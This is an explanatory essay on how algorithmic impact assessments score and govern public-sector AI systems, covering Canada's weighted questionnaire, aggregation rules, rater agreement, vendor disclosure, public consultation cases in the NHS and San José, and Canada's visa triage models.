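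Defenders of grading reply that few rights are absolute in this way. European human rights law lets a government interfere with privacy if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Someone therefore has to judge how serious the interference is and whether the aim justifies it. Julia Straatman, who has led FRAIA sessions, phrased the question this way to the Government of the Netherlands (2024): "are benefits and costs in proportion to each other?" Officials who refuse to grade the harm still have to answer this, and they may not write their answer down. If they use a grid, a recipient's lawyer can see that they rated the harm "medium" and argue that two months without rent money is serious.

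This is a good argument for recording the judgement, but a grid records only the severity and likelihood of the harm. To judge whether the model is proportionate, the city must also know how much fraud the model would find and what other methods would find it. In the example, the most important fact was that a simple comparison of incomes worked almost as well, and this appears nowhere on the grid. A rating, whether high or low, therefore can't show whether the model is proportionate.

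HUDERIA and FRAIA both combine limits with weighing. Under HUDERIA, a team may reject a system because its risks outweigh its benefits, or because its use is incompatible with respect for human rights, whatever the benefits. A FRAIA team checks at the start whether the AI Act bans the system, and applies any specific law before it rates severity. The more severe the rating, the more evidence the organisation needs to justify the algorithm. Grades used this way largely avoid the objection that scoring lets organisations trade rights for benefits, because they don't set a level of benefit at which the organisation may go ahead.

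The objection also applies to FRAIA's final part, where the organisation weighs its own costs alongside people's rights. The responsible official must review the remaining risks and consciously accept or reject them. In the city's case, the official would be accepting them on behalf of the benefit recipients, who would bear the harm and may not have taken part in the assessment.

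## What a total score can and cannot show

Unlike FRAIA, Canada's questionnaire adds up points from very different areas. Designers who add or average answers into a risk or conformity score have to decide in advance how much each area counts.

### Trading one area against another

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the system's result in one area, from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight of that area, meaning the most it can contribute to the total. With the maximum points that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes for each area, Canada's raw impact score is:

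R = 22 × project + 17 × system + 15 × algorithm + 8 × decision + 52 × impact + 55 × data

A system that collects 40 per cent of the possible data points, for example, gets 22 points from that area.

A point counts the same wherever it comes from, so a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. This is called compensation. In version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, a department could have avoided four points by disconnecting its software from other IT systems, which would have offset four extra points for harm to people's health or income.

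Two hypothetical systems show how far high scores in some areas can compensate for low scores in others. One gets every available point for its impact on people and for the type of decision, and none for anything else. The other gets no points in those two areas and every available point in the rest.

| Area | Maximum | Grave effects, no other risk points | No effects, every other risk point |
|---|---|---|---|
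| Impact and decision | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Project, system, algorithm and data | 109 | 0 | 109 |
| **Total** | **169** | **60 (36%)** | **109 (64%)** |
| **Level** | | **II** | **III** |

The total score places the system with the worst possible effects on people at Level II, one level below the system with no effects on people. Level II systems may make decisions without human involvement.

Neither system is likely to exist. Software that can seriously harm people almost always uses personal data, which adds points, and it often serves disadvantaged groups, which adds more. Even mild answers can carry a point, so hardly any real system would get zero in a whole area. But the example does show that answers about impact and decision, however grave, cannot put a system in Level III by themselves. Level III starts at 87 points, and at least 27 of those have to come from elsewhere. Two systems with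 identical effects on people can therefore land in different levels because one uses more data sources.

There is a case for counting those sources, since combining records creates privacy risks that the impact questions may miss. The level then measures how much could go wrong in a project generally, rather than how badly the software could hurt someone.

### Four rules and two programs

Other rules limit or prevent compensation. Suppose a city's benefits office is choosing between two programs, Alder and Birch, and an assessor has given each program a conformity score out of 100 for each of three values, where higher is better.

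| Value | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 90 | 65 |
| Fairness | 40 | 75 |
| Transparency | 95 | 70 |

The better program depends on the rule:

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 75 | 70 | Alder leads |
| Average, fairness counts double | 66 | 71 | Birch leads |
| The worst area decides | 40 | 65 | Birch leads |
| Minimum of 60 for each value | Fails on fairness | Passes | Only Birch is acceptable |
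| Minimum of 70 for each value | Fails on fairness | Fails on privacy | Neither is acceptable |
| Profile with no total | 90, 40, 95 | 65, 75, 70 | No ranking |

The first two rows use the same formula and evidence and differ only in the weights. If privacy and transparency share the remaining weight equally, the programs swap ranks once the weight on fairness rises from a third to about 42 per cent. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. An office that reports only "75 against 70" leaves out how much the ranking depends on the weights. It could add one sentence giving the range of weights for which Alder stays ahead.

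Small changes to a points scheme can unintentionally have similar effects. By May 2026, for example, the Secretariat had raised the maximum mitigation score from 75 points to 77, so an office now needs 62 points instead of 60 to get the deduction.

Scoring a system by its worst area alone removes compensation completely but ignores most of the evidence. A third program with 64 for privacy and 100 for both other values would rank below Birch, although it is only one point worse on privacy and far better on the other two. If the lowest score is also the one the assessor is least sure of, the result depends on a guess. Applied to Canada's six areas, the rule would put the invented system with grave effects in Level IV, along with any system that has the maximum score for data risk, however mild its effects.

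Setting a minimum score for each value rules out more programs. The office can then use price or an average score to choose among the programs that pass. Germany's MISSION KI standard works roughly this way, with a required grade for each criterion. But the minimum is hard to choose. The office buys Birch if the minimum is 60 and nothing if it is 70, and it can't tell from the scores which threshold is better.

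A profile of separate scores loses the least information. The city council can see that Alder is excellent on privacy and poor on fairness, and it can debate whether that matters. But the council must then weigh the scores itself. A government that wants to require a human decision-maker for risky systems also needs a rule for deciding which profiles count as risky.

The right rule depends on whether the office would accept unfair refusals in exchange for enough privacy. If it wouldn't, an average is the wrong tool whatever the weights, because it always lets enough privacy make up for unfair refusals. Minimum requirements suit values that the law protects from such trade-offs, and a total can still help with the rest.

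### Adding grades, multiplying grades

An assessment has to turn answers such as "light" or "serious" into numbers before it can add them up. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults in the usual ways of doing this. It relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades or places in a race, only the order means anything. The places show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. Addition needs an interval scale, such as temperature, where every step is the same size. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight, where it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as heavy as another.

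Grades of harm are ordinal. "Serious" is worse than "medium" and "medium" is worse than "light", but nobody has measured whether the two steps are equal. Suppose an assessor rates three harms for each of two systems. The school admissions program gets "medium" for all three, and the fraud model gets "light" twice and "serious" once.

| Numbers for light, medium and serious | Admissions program | Fraud model |
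|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 6 | 12 |

Both sets of numbers keep the grades in the same order, but they rank the systems in opposite ways. The first set is no more neutral than the second, because using it means assuming that one serious harm and one light harm are together exactly as bad as two medium ones. Few people would notice that they had agreed to this.

Many risk methods multiply a grade for severity by a grade for likelihood. With grades from 1 to 3, a serious but unlikely harm scores 3 × 1 and a light but likely one scores 1 × 3. Both score 3, but the risks are equal only if the serious harm is as many times worse than the light one as the likely harm is more probable than the unlikely one.

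Researchers can check such ratings where real quantities exist. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and his colleagues that compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent, and the small spills get a "medium" risk rating while the large one gets "high". But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

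Krisper concludes that assessors should give up such grids and estimate actual quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty. This is good advice for fuel, but it is harder to follow for dignity or free expression, which have no unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the European Commission said it could not quantify the Act's effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes put a price on such harms. One EU ruling awarded a person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his data abroad. But that figure settled one claim, and it would be a poor basis for comparing the harm of unlawful data transfers with that of a wrongful arrest.

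The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without saying how to combine them. The most obvious reading is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each possible event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A score that multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity can understate harms that are rare but terrible. Suppose people had agreed on a severity of 1,000 for an eviction and 5 for a late letter. A benefits program with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an eviction would have an expected risk of 1. A program with a 50% chance of sending a letter late would have an expected risk of 2.5, so it would count as more dangerous.

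Gasiola and colleagues describe two alternatives. A regulator can set a severity threshold and consider probability only for the systems above it, or start with probability instead. The two orders can pick out different systems as high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act mostly puts severity first. For example, it bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable the harm is in a given case. Putting severity first also has a mathematical advantage, because a threshold such as "serious or worse" uses only the order of the grades and doesn't require assuming that the steps between them are equal.

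The choice of method matters most when the organisation being assessed makes that choice. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever interpretation gives them the lower risk class. A provider could collect very little data about its system, observe no harm, and report that the probability of harm is zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least show how much the result depends on the choice.

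### Would two assessors reach the same score?

Even a perfect formula gives unreliable results if two careful people put different answers into it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a classroom exercise that came close to testing whether this happens. In March 2023, 38 students on an AI ethics course formed teams of three or four in one 80-minute online class. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team completed one of three questionnaires, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's council of chief information officers, or Microsoft.

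Teams of students had to assess an imaginary company's lifelike video chatbot. Half of the teams assessed a version for general use, and the other half assessed a version that interviews job applicants. The students answered a short survey before and after the assessment.

Half of the participants changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell slightly. They also proposed more concrete safeguards than before. But Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and every team completed an assessment, so an hour's discussion without a questionnaire might have had the same effect.

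The questionnaire influenced what people noticed, which is the more useful finding for scoring. Five students listed stereotyping as a new concern afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which mentions it. Several who had used the American form, the only one that covers children, began to worry about them. A team can't score a harm it hasn't thought of, so two teams with different forms would probably disagree about which harms to score for the same chatbot.

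One student who used Microsoft's form also thought the answers "could vary a lot depending on who fills out the AIIA" (AI impact assessment). Several who used Canada's form didn't understand how it produced its scores or found them hard to interpret. One wanted to see which other answers would have lowered the score. That would help a team improve its design, but it would equally help a dishonest team choose answers that lower its score. The study did not compare different teams' scores, so it doesn't show whether they would agree.

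Practitioners have similar trouble with legal categories. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI systems under the AI Act with an online questionnaire. Several of the first 11, who worked under observation, misclassified their systems because they answered the question about prohibited practices based on possible misuse rather than intended use. Of the 67 who then worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Each person classified a different system, so this study couldn't measure agreement either.

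Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured it, with very uneven results:

| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) | Security threats to a payment system for AI agents; eight raters | The same severity band in 92% of pairwise comparisons |
| *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) | Benefits, risks and safeguards proposed in 15 workshops; five raters for each | 0.69 to 0.85 (Kendall's W) |
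| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) | 30 ratings of security controls, from 0 to 3; two raters | The same level in 60%, within one level in 97% |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) | AI responses about mental health; three experts | 0.27 (intraclass correlation) |

The figures are not directly comparable. Kendall's W, for instance, measures whether raters rank items in the same order. If one rater's scores were always two points higher than another's, W could still be a perfect 1, but a scoring system with fixed thresholds would put many items in different classes.

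The 97 per cent for security controls is also less impressive than it looks, because two people picking at random from the scale's four levels would be within one level of each other 62.5 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large disagreements. The two assessors differed mainly when a document described a control but they found no direct evidence that anyone enforced it. Impact assessments contain many similar questions, such as whether an office has a process for testing its data.

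In the payments study, the raters had almost ideal conditions. They practised on two examples, used a detailed rubric with 21 factors, and didn't have to decide which version of the system to assess. They could also answer individual questions differently and still reach the same broad severity band. The 92 per cent agreement is not corrected for chance, and raters would often agree by chance if most threats belong in one band. But the raters also matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 ratings, so trained people can reproduce a coarse classification when the questions are narrow.

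The mental health experts' disagreement, by contrast, followed a pattern, because they held different views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress. They disagreed most about ethical boundaries and disclaimers, where the correlation was only 0.09. Rating chatbot responses is not an impact assessment, but judging how seriously software affects dignity is more like rating those responses than checking a security control. More training won't make people agree if they understand the question but have different values, and the average of their scores may be a number that none of them thinks is right.

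### Language models as assessors

The same language model could assess every department's answers, which might remove some of this variation. The results so far are about privacy and security, and come mostly from small or older models.

*PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the system descriptions from 73 privacy impact assessments by US federal agencies and asked them to list risks and safeguards. Another model compared the lists with what the agencies had written. The best performer, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.40 for risks and 0.42 for safeguards on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the agency's items and adds few others. Comparing each agency's text with text from another assessment chosen at random gave a score of just under 0.2, so the models did more than repeat standard phrases.

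The risks the models missed matter more than the average. Across all runs, the models missed 91 per cent of the risks that people would be unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency held about them. They missed 31 per cent of the risks of unauthorised access, which were much more common. An office that relied on such a model would get a reasonable list of security risks but would probably overlook applicants who can't contest a refusal. A model's score also falls when it names a real risk that the agency left out, so a mismatch isn't always the model's mistake.

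In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in 18 cybersecurity questions. Their ratings averaged 1.94, while the human experts' averaged 3.60. A model that gave the same low rating every time would be perfectly consistent, but every department that used it would get lighter duties than the experts thought necessary. Newer models may well be more consistent and closer to the experts, but a department would need to compare them with human assessors on its own questionnaire before relying on them.

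### When a rough score is enough

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, is more concerned about how much people trust a score than about how it is calculated. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the Forum's review of tools for governing AI, warns that a score can be wrong or misread, and that a poor tool gives false confidence. More than 38 per cent of the tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. Those were technical measures of fairness and explainability, so the figure isn't an error rate for questionnaires like Canada's.

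Their comparison with credit scores is more relevant to Canada. A credit score also combines many different facts into one number, but lenders can check it against whether borrowers repay. In many countries the law also lets people correct errors and dispute the result. Kaye and Dixon want the makers of AI governance tools to validate scores similarly, with objective criteria and for the specific context. For an impact score, this would mean checking whether Level III systems cause more harm than Level II systems. Canada instead bases its weights on officials' judgement of how important each question is.

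Dawn Hall of the Treasury Board team defended the score to Kaye as an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. Writing about the AI Act, Gasiola and colleagues similarly argue that a government has to classify systems somehow unless it wants to treat them all alike. Without a formula, officials would still decide which systems need an outside reviewer, but outsiders would find it harder to see why.

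This defence is convincing for systems in the middle of a level. A system with a raw score of 107 stays in Level III even if the assessor is wrong by 19 points in either direction. The defence fails near the boundaries, where one disputed answer can change which duties apply. It also justifies only sorting systems into levels. A department can't use it to argue that a system with 95 points is more dangerous than one with 90, or that its software has become safer because its score fell by five.

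A department could handle scores near a boundary by calculating the total twice, first with every doubtful answer at its lowest value and then with each at its highest. Suppose the visa software gets 83 points the first way, which is Level II, and 95 the second, which is Level III, with no deduction for safeguards. If the office can't settle the doubtful answers, it should take on the duties of Level III, because an unnecessary human check takes some staff time, while a missing one could leave an applicant with a wrong refusal that no officer looked at.

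## Who answers the questions, who checks them and who can object

An office can test how much its doubtful answers matter only if it knows which ones are doubtful. Often it doesn't, because many public bodies buy their software and rely on the seller to describe it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Brauneis and Goodman requested records about algorithms from 42 American agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as what data the software had learned from.

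### What vendors disclose

Kuehnert and colleagues studied the AI FactSheet, a form meant to solve this problem. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments founded in 2023, asks vendors (companies that sell AI systems) to complete it. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance, and more than 300 public organisations use it. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two of the researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. The scores reflect how much a vendor disclosed, whether or not it was true.

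Vendors did best at describing their products' uses and limits, for which 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images". Ten more named the type of data, such as old project files from city permit departments, but rarely said where it came from. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can't interpret that figure without knowing what the tests contained.

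The interviews help to explain these gaps. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, so many vendors treated them as advertising. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent, which doesn't show whether the reports were right. Others worried that public-records laws would reveal their methods to competitors. Some didn't know the answers because they had built their products on another company's model and had no access to its training data. Not every buyer pressed for details, either. A finance specialist in one city government cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it was programmed.

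Officials who have to answer an impact assessment's questions about training data and bias depend on the same vendors for their facts. A FactSheet is a different document, though, and a law or contract might make vendors disclose more. In Canada, officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so a vendor's failure to disclose a risk could even lower the system's risk score.

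Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who reviews what, then check the answer with a pilot project or an independent audit. The coalition mainly checks whether vendors have filled in the whole form, and leaves each government to judge the content.

### What assessors choose to measure

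Even an office that has all the facts must decide which effects to measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct impacts by agreeing with others on what to measure and what to compare it with, rather than simply discovering them.

In an environmental assessment, experts estimate how much pollution a project would add to a river, compared with what the river would contain without the project. Only one of these futures will happen, so the comparison is partly hypothetical. The experts also measure the water, but the harm is that people fall ill or can't eat their crops. Connecting the two takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist can explain how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist how it affects children's learning. Without the clinician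 and the psychologist, the assessors could report the pollution accurately and still miss its effects on children.

The same thing can happen with software. A benefits office might measure wrong refusals by counting those overturned on appeal. This count leaves out claimants who give up before appealing, and they may be the people who most need the money.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that impacts are real. They want experts from several disciplines and the people affected to help choose measures that closely reflect the harm. Such measures are hard to standardize because harm depends on each person's circumstances, but a standard measure lets a government compare fifty systems. The benefits office could keep its appeal figures for comparison and also ask claimants why they gave up.

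Metcalf and colleagues also examine who judges the result. The American environmental procedure separates the developer from the agency that can demand changes, but in a privacy impact assessment, an agency assesses itself and declares the result adequate. A company that commissions a human rights assessment likewise decides which findings to act on. Defenders of these assessments reply that the public can also judge the company, through boycotts or bad publicity, but people can do this only if they find out about the problem.

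### Why firms treat assessments as paperwork

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) expects firms to resist even a compulsory assessment. Selbst argues that a law requiring assessments should make firms consider social effects and reduce harm before they develop a product. It should also leave a record of their decisions and tests for future policymakers.

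Selbst thinks firms will mostly frustrate the goal of early action, at least in the short term. Only the people building a system know enough to assess it, so a regulator has to trust their good faith and give them a lot of discretion. But they work for a company that wants to make a profit and avoid liability. Suppose an engineer suspects that a hiring program underrates older applicants. If the engineer writes this down and an applicant later sues, the document will show that the company knew. A company lawyer may therefore prefer a sentence such as "the team considered fairness", which meets the form's requirements without admitting anything. Officials at a public agency have no profits to protect, but they have deadlines and may also want to avoid embarrassing admissions.

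Selbst is more hopeful about the record, because policymakers can learn from it even if firms don't comply fully. The FactSheets support this view. Most would be little help to a city choosing a product, but together the 39 forms show which questions vendors avoid, and the coalition could use this to write stricter questions.

He also expects assessments to help build a culture of accountability in the industry over time, which would reduce the need for enforcement. There is less evidence for this. Five years after his article, most of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, but their FactSheets were still mostly vague.

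Selbst recommends fitting the law to the way engineers work. He says regulators should learn at which "pause points" in development a firm can hand over information, and use documents the industry already produces. This would make it easier for firms to comply, but they could still leave out what they don't want others to know. Several organisations have therefore tried to bring outsiders into the process.

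### A patient panel for NHS images

The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of X-rays and scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) proposed that every applicant should first complete an assessment in seven steps:

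1. Self-assessment. The applicant's team discusses a set of questions for two or three hours and writes up its answers. It describes the best and worst outcomes, the people at risk, and how hard each harm would be to detect and put right.
2. Filtering. The committee that controls access to the images turns away applications that are incomplete, hard to understand or reveal unacceptable risks.
3. Workshop. The Lab recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, mainly from underrepresented groups. Eight to twelve of them attend each workshop, where they hear from the developers and discuss the possible harms. Two independent experts support them, and a rapporteur writes an account that the panellists check.
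4. Revision. The team updates its answers to take account of the workshop.
5. Decision. The committee reads the new answers and the rapporteur's account, then grants or refuses access.
6. Publication. The NHS puts the assessment in a central place, probably the platform's website.
7. Repetition. The team returns to the assessment after significant changes, and the committee can make continued access depend on a later review.

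The process produces no total score, and applicants don't assign their system a risk level. Under an earlier draft, applicants would have run their own workshops. But small research groups lacked the staff and money to do this, and the designers feared that applicants would play down the panellists' concerns. The designers therefore gave the job to the NHS AI Lab, which is independent of the applicants but not of the NHS. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought it preferable for the organiser to be independent of both.

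The Lab also asked whether, if there were too many applications, it could hold workshops only for the most important ones. The designers advised against this at first, because someone would have to guess which projects were risky before the panel had discussed them.

People outside a development team can know things the team doesn't. Researchers studying an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand found that it depended on good lighting and a stable internet connection. When the tool failed, staff were supposed to refer patients to a hospital, but some patients would have struggled to travel that far. The researchers learned this from clinicians, and patients could probably have told them too.

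The design's main strength is that the committee controls access to images the applicants want, so a company that ignores the panel may not get them. However, the panellists have no veto. Committees like this one have also tended to concentrate on privacy, so its members would need to learn about other kinds of harm.

The published evidence doesn't show whether any of this worked. The platform didn't exist when the designers wrote their proposal, and they said the process still needed testing. The NHS AI Lab agreed to a trial. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, says the assessment "is being trialled" for access to collections such as the national database of Covid chest images. A notice on the page says the programme has been completed. The page gives no results, such as whether a panel's objections ever changed a product or led the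 committee to refuse access.

### Street cameras in San José

In San José, California, an assessment took place during a real project. In July 2023 the city council told its staff to find out whether image-recognition software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a city vehicle that occasionally drove through one district. Companies used the pictures to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

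The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already working with Data & Society on an impact assessment, which Young and Kneese (2025) describe in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. The organisers asked residents about the pilot before the city decided whether to use the technology more widely. Many participants worked for immigrants' rights, and the city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people.

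Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles, when they needed housing and support. They wanted to know whether the software was meant for enforcement, safety or help. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. The city could not have answered that question by changing the software, and a questionnaire about the system's accuracy would not have covered it.

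While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page article about the pilot, and the public reacted fiercely. City staff said they would reassess the project. The city then stopped trying to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety.

Young and Kneese think that the article did more than their assessment to make the city act, although both raised many of the same concerns. The assessment may have influenced what the city did instead, since residents had named road safety as a priority. This is one case, described by members of the organisation that ran the assessment, and nobody knows what the city would have done without the article. But it fits the argument of Metcalf and colleagues, because the residents could explain their concerns to the city but could not make it respond, and the newspaper brought public pressure.

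Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, work with journalists and advocacy groups, and hold some sessions in public. City staff told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. But working closely with the press may make a city less willing to let assessors see its systems. Young and Kneese also want to keep separate sessions for the people most at risk, which makes sense because someone who lives in a van may not want to say so at a public hearing.

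They regard a slower timetable as a benefit in itself because it gives city workers time to listen and change their plans. This may be true, but in San José the extra time alone did not change the project.

### Expert and public review by law

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) would give objections like those in San José a legal basis. The institute, an independent non-profit organisation, wrote them for legislators inside and outside the EU. A public authority would go through these steps:

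1. Screening. Legislators list the systems that always need an assessment and those that never do. For any other system, the authority answers a questionnaire modelled on Canada's and publishes its answers within two weeks. It must do an assessment if the risk is at least substantial.
2. Report. The authority describes the system, its effects, its safeguards and any reasonable alternatives, and explains why using it is legal. The company that built the system has to provide the necessary information, and the authority must secure this duty in the contract or by similar means. The authority's own staff carry out the final tests.
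3. Expert audit. If the system is high-risk, an independent board checks the report. Its members can examine the source code and data and try out the system. They may have no ties to the authority or the company.
4. Public consultation. For the same systems, the authority then publishes its report and the audit, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It must make sure that the people specifically affected can take part.
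5. Decision. The authority considers the comments, gives reasons for its decision and publishes them with the report.
6. Review. The authority looks at the system again after six months of use and then at least every two years. It does so sooner if it finds signs of serious effects that it didn't foresee.

Like the comment period that AI Now proposed, the consultation comes before the authority decides. The duty to provide information also addresses the weakness of the FactSheets, because a city can refuse to sign a contract with a vendor that won't answer. A small town may still find it hard to impose such terms on a large AI company whose model its supplier uses.

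Members of the public with a sufficient interest, and certain non-governmental organisations, could complain to a supervisory authority that a system hadn't had a proper assessment. The supervisor would normally have three months to decide. It could first recommend that the authority using the system stop doing so and then, if necessary, order that authority to stop or take it to court. If the supervisor rejected the complaint, the complainants could go to court themselves. A claimant could also challenge an individual refusal in court on the grounds that the software behind it had never been properly assessed.

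But people could complain only about a missing or inadequate assessment, not about a decision they simply disagreed with. The European Law Institute stresses that the assessment "is not a licensing procedure". If the experts and the public both objected to a system, the authority could answer them and use it anyway, provided it complied with other laws.

The authority also decides whether its system counts as high-risk, unless the system is on the list of those that always do. An authority that underestimates the risk would therefore avoid both the experts and the consultation, much as a Canadian department avoids peer review if it rates its system Level I. Publishing the screening answers gives outsiders some chance to notice an underestimate.

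One of the institute's sample questions could make this problem worse by taking ten points off the risk score if another authority has already assessed the same system in a comparable context. An irreversible effect, by comparison, might add only three. The institute reasons that a widely used system carries less risk. But if the first assessment was poor, later authorities could use it to escape review.

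The institute's rules are a template with no legal force unless legislators adopt them. Legislators would also have to finish them. The institute left both lists of systems blank and gave only sample screening questions because it thought setting the weights was partly a political task. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, written later, requires neither an expert audit nor a public consultation.

### What publication makes possible

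Publishing an office's answers lets outsiders check them. For example, readers can notice the contradictory answers about Canada's employment insurance model only because the department published them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2022 that publishing an assessment is not enough for accountability, because people must also be able to challenge its findings. A reader who spots a mistake needs someone with a duty to respond, and must spot it while the office can still change its plans. The European Law Institute's consultation would meet both conditions. In the NHS design, the panel would discuss an application before the committee decided, but other members of the public would see the assessment only afterwards.

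Companies object that publication gives away trade secrets. Under the model rules, information that the law already protects, such as trade secrets and personal data, stays confidential. An authority or company that wants to keep anything else confidential must justify it, and the authority must weigh the request against the need for transparency. The authority then publishes an edited report, and the supervisor receives the full one.

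This arrangement answers most of the objection. Residents can learn how often benefits software wrongly refuses single parents, even if they never see its code. But they have to trust the experts and the supervisor about the parts they can't see.

People write more cautiously when they expect others to read their answers. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning anyone could obtain its answers under freedom of information law. An office could ask for a detailed document for reviewers and a shorter one for the public. This might produce franker answers, although the office couldn't promise to keep the detailed version secret if such a law covered it.

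Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but not to skip the assessment. The European Law Institute suggests exemptions mainly for national security systems, on the grounds that they are unsuitable for so much public scrutiny. However, experts with security clearance could review such a system without publishing anything. An exemption removes that review too, even though people who are wrongly suspected may have few other ways to object.

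Officials also worry that people will use published information to game a system, and the institute's questionnaire includes a question on whether they have considered this risk. If a city revealed that its fraud model looks for homes with unusually low electricity use, a person claiming benefits for an empty flat could leave the lights on. But a fraudster gains nothing from knowing how many innocent people the model selects, whether it selects people born abroad more often, or how to complain. The city could publish all of that and keep the model's exact thresholds secret.

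Sometimes it is useful for people to adapt to the software. If claimants learn that a missing payslip delays their claim, most will send the payslip.

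## What public bodies' assessments show

Canada's immigration department runs software much like the imagined visa office's, and it has published its assessment. Such documents are relevant to whether public bodies carry out the assessments they should, whether their answers are accurate, and whether the process changes any systems. A public body can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

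### How Canada sorts visa applications

In 2018 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using statistical models to sort online applications for temporary resident visas from China and India. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for applicants from all other countries. The three models work in the same way:

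1. The software sorts each application by complexity. An application may count as routine if, for example, Canada has approved the same person for a visit in the past ten years.
2. For some routine applications, the software approves eligibility, meaning that the person meets the requirements for a visit.
3. An officer checks those applicants for security risks and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can also reopen the question of eligibility.
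4. The remaining applications go to officers, who assess both eligibility and admissibility.

The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports an 87 per cent gain in speed for eligibility checks on simple files. The department had spent about 15 million Canadian dollars on its advanced analytics work over five years, mostly on salaries, hardware and software.

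As a safeguard, officers fully review a percentage of the applications that the software has approved. These reviews can find applications that the software should not have approved, but not simple ones that it wrongly treated as complex, because the sample contains only approvals. The check therefore protects the visa rules more than it protects applicants.

IRCC's assessment rated the system Level II, or moderate impact. The department chose "little to no impact" when asked about effects on people's rights and freedoms. As Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?*, the department justified this answer by saying that the software only sorts and approves, and that it follows immigration law. The department also described the algorithm as easy to explain, but gave little detail on which facts the models use or how they define complexity. It reported having procedures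 for testing bias and recording when officers override the software, but repeatedly noted that the documents weren't public.

There is a reasonable case for the "little to no" answer. An applicant whom the software doesn't approve gets a full assessment by an officer, as everyone did before 2018. The software therefore helps some people and harms nobody, provided that officers treat the remaining files as they would have without it and that those applicants don't wait longer because of it.

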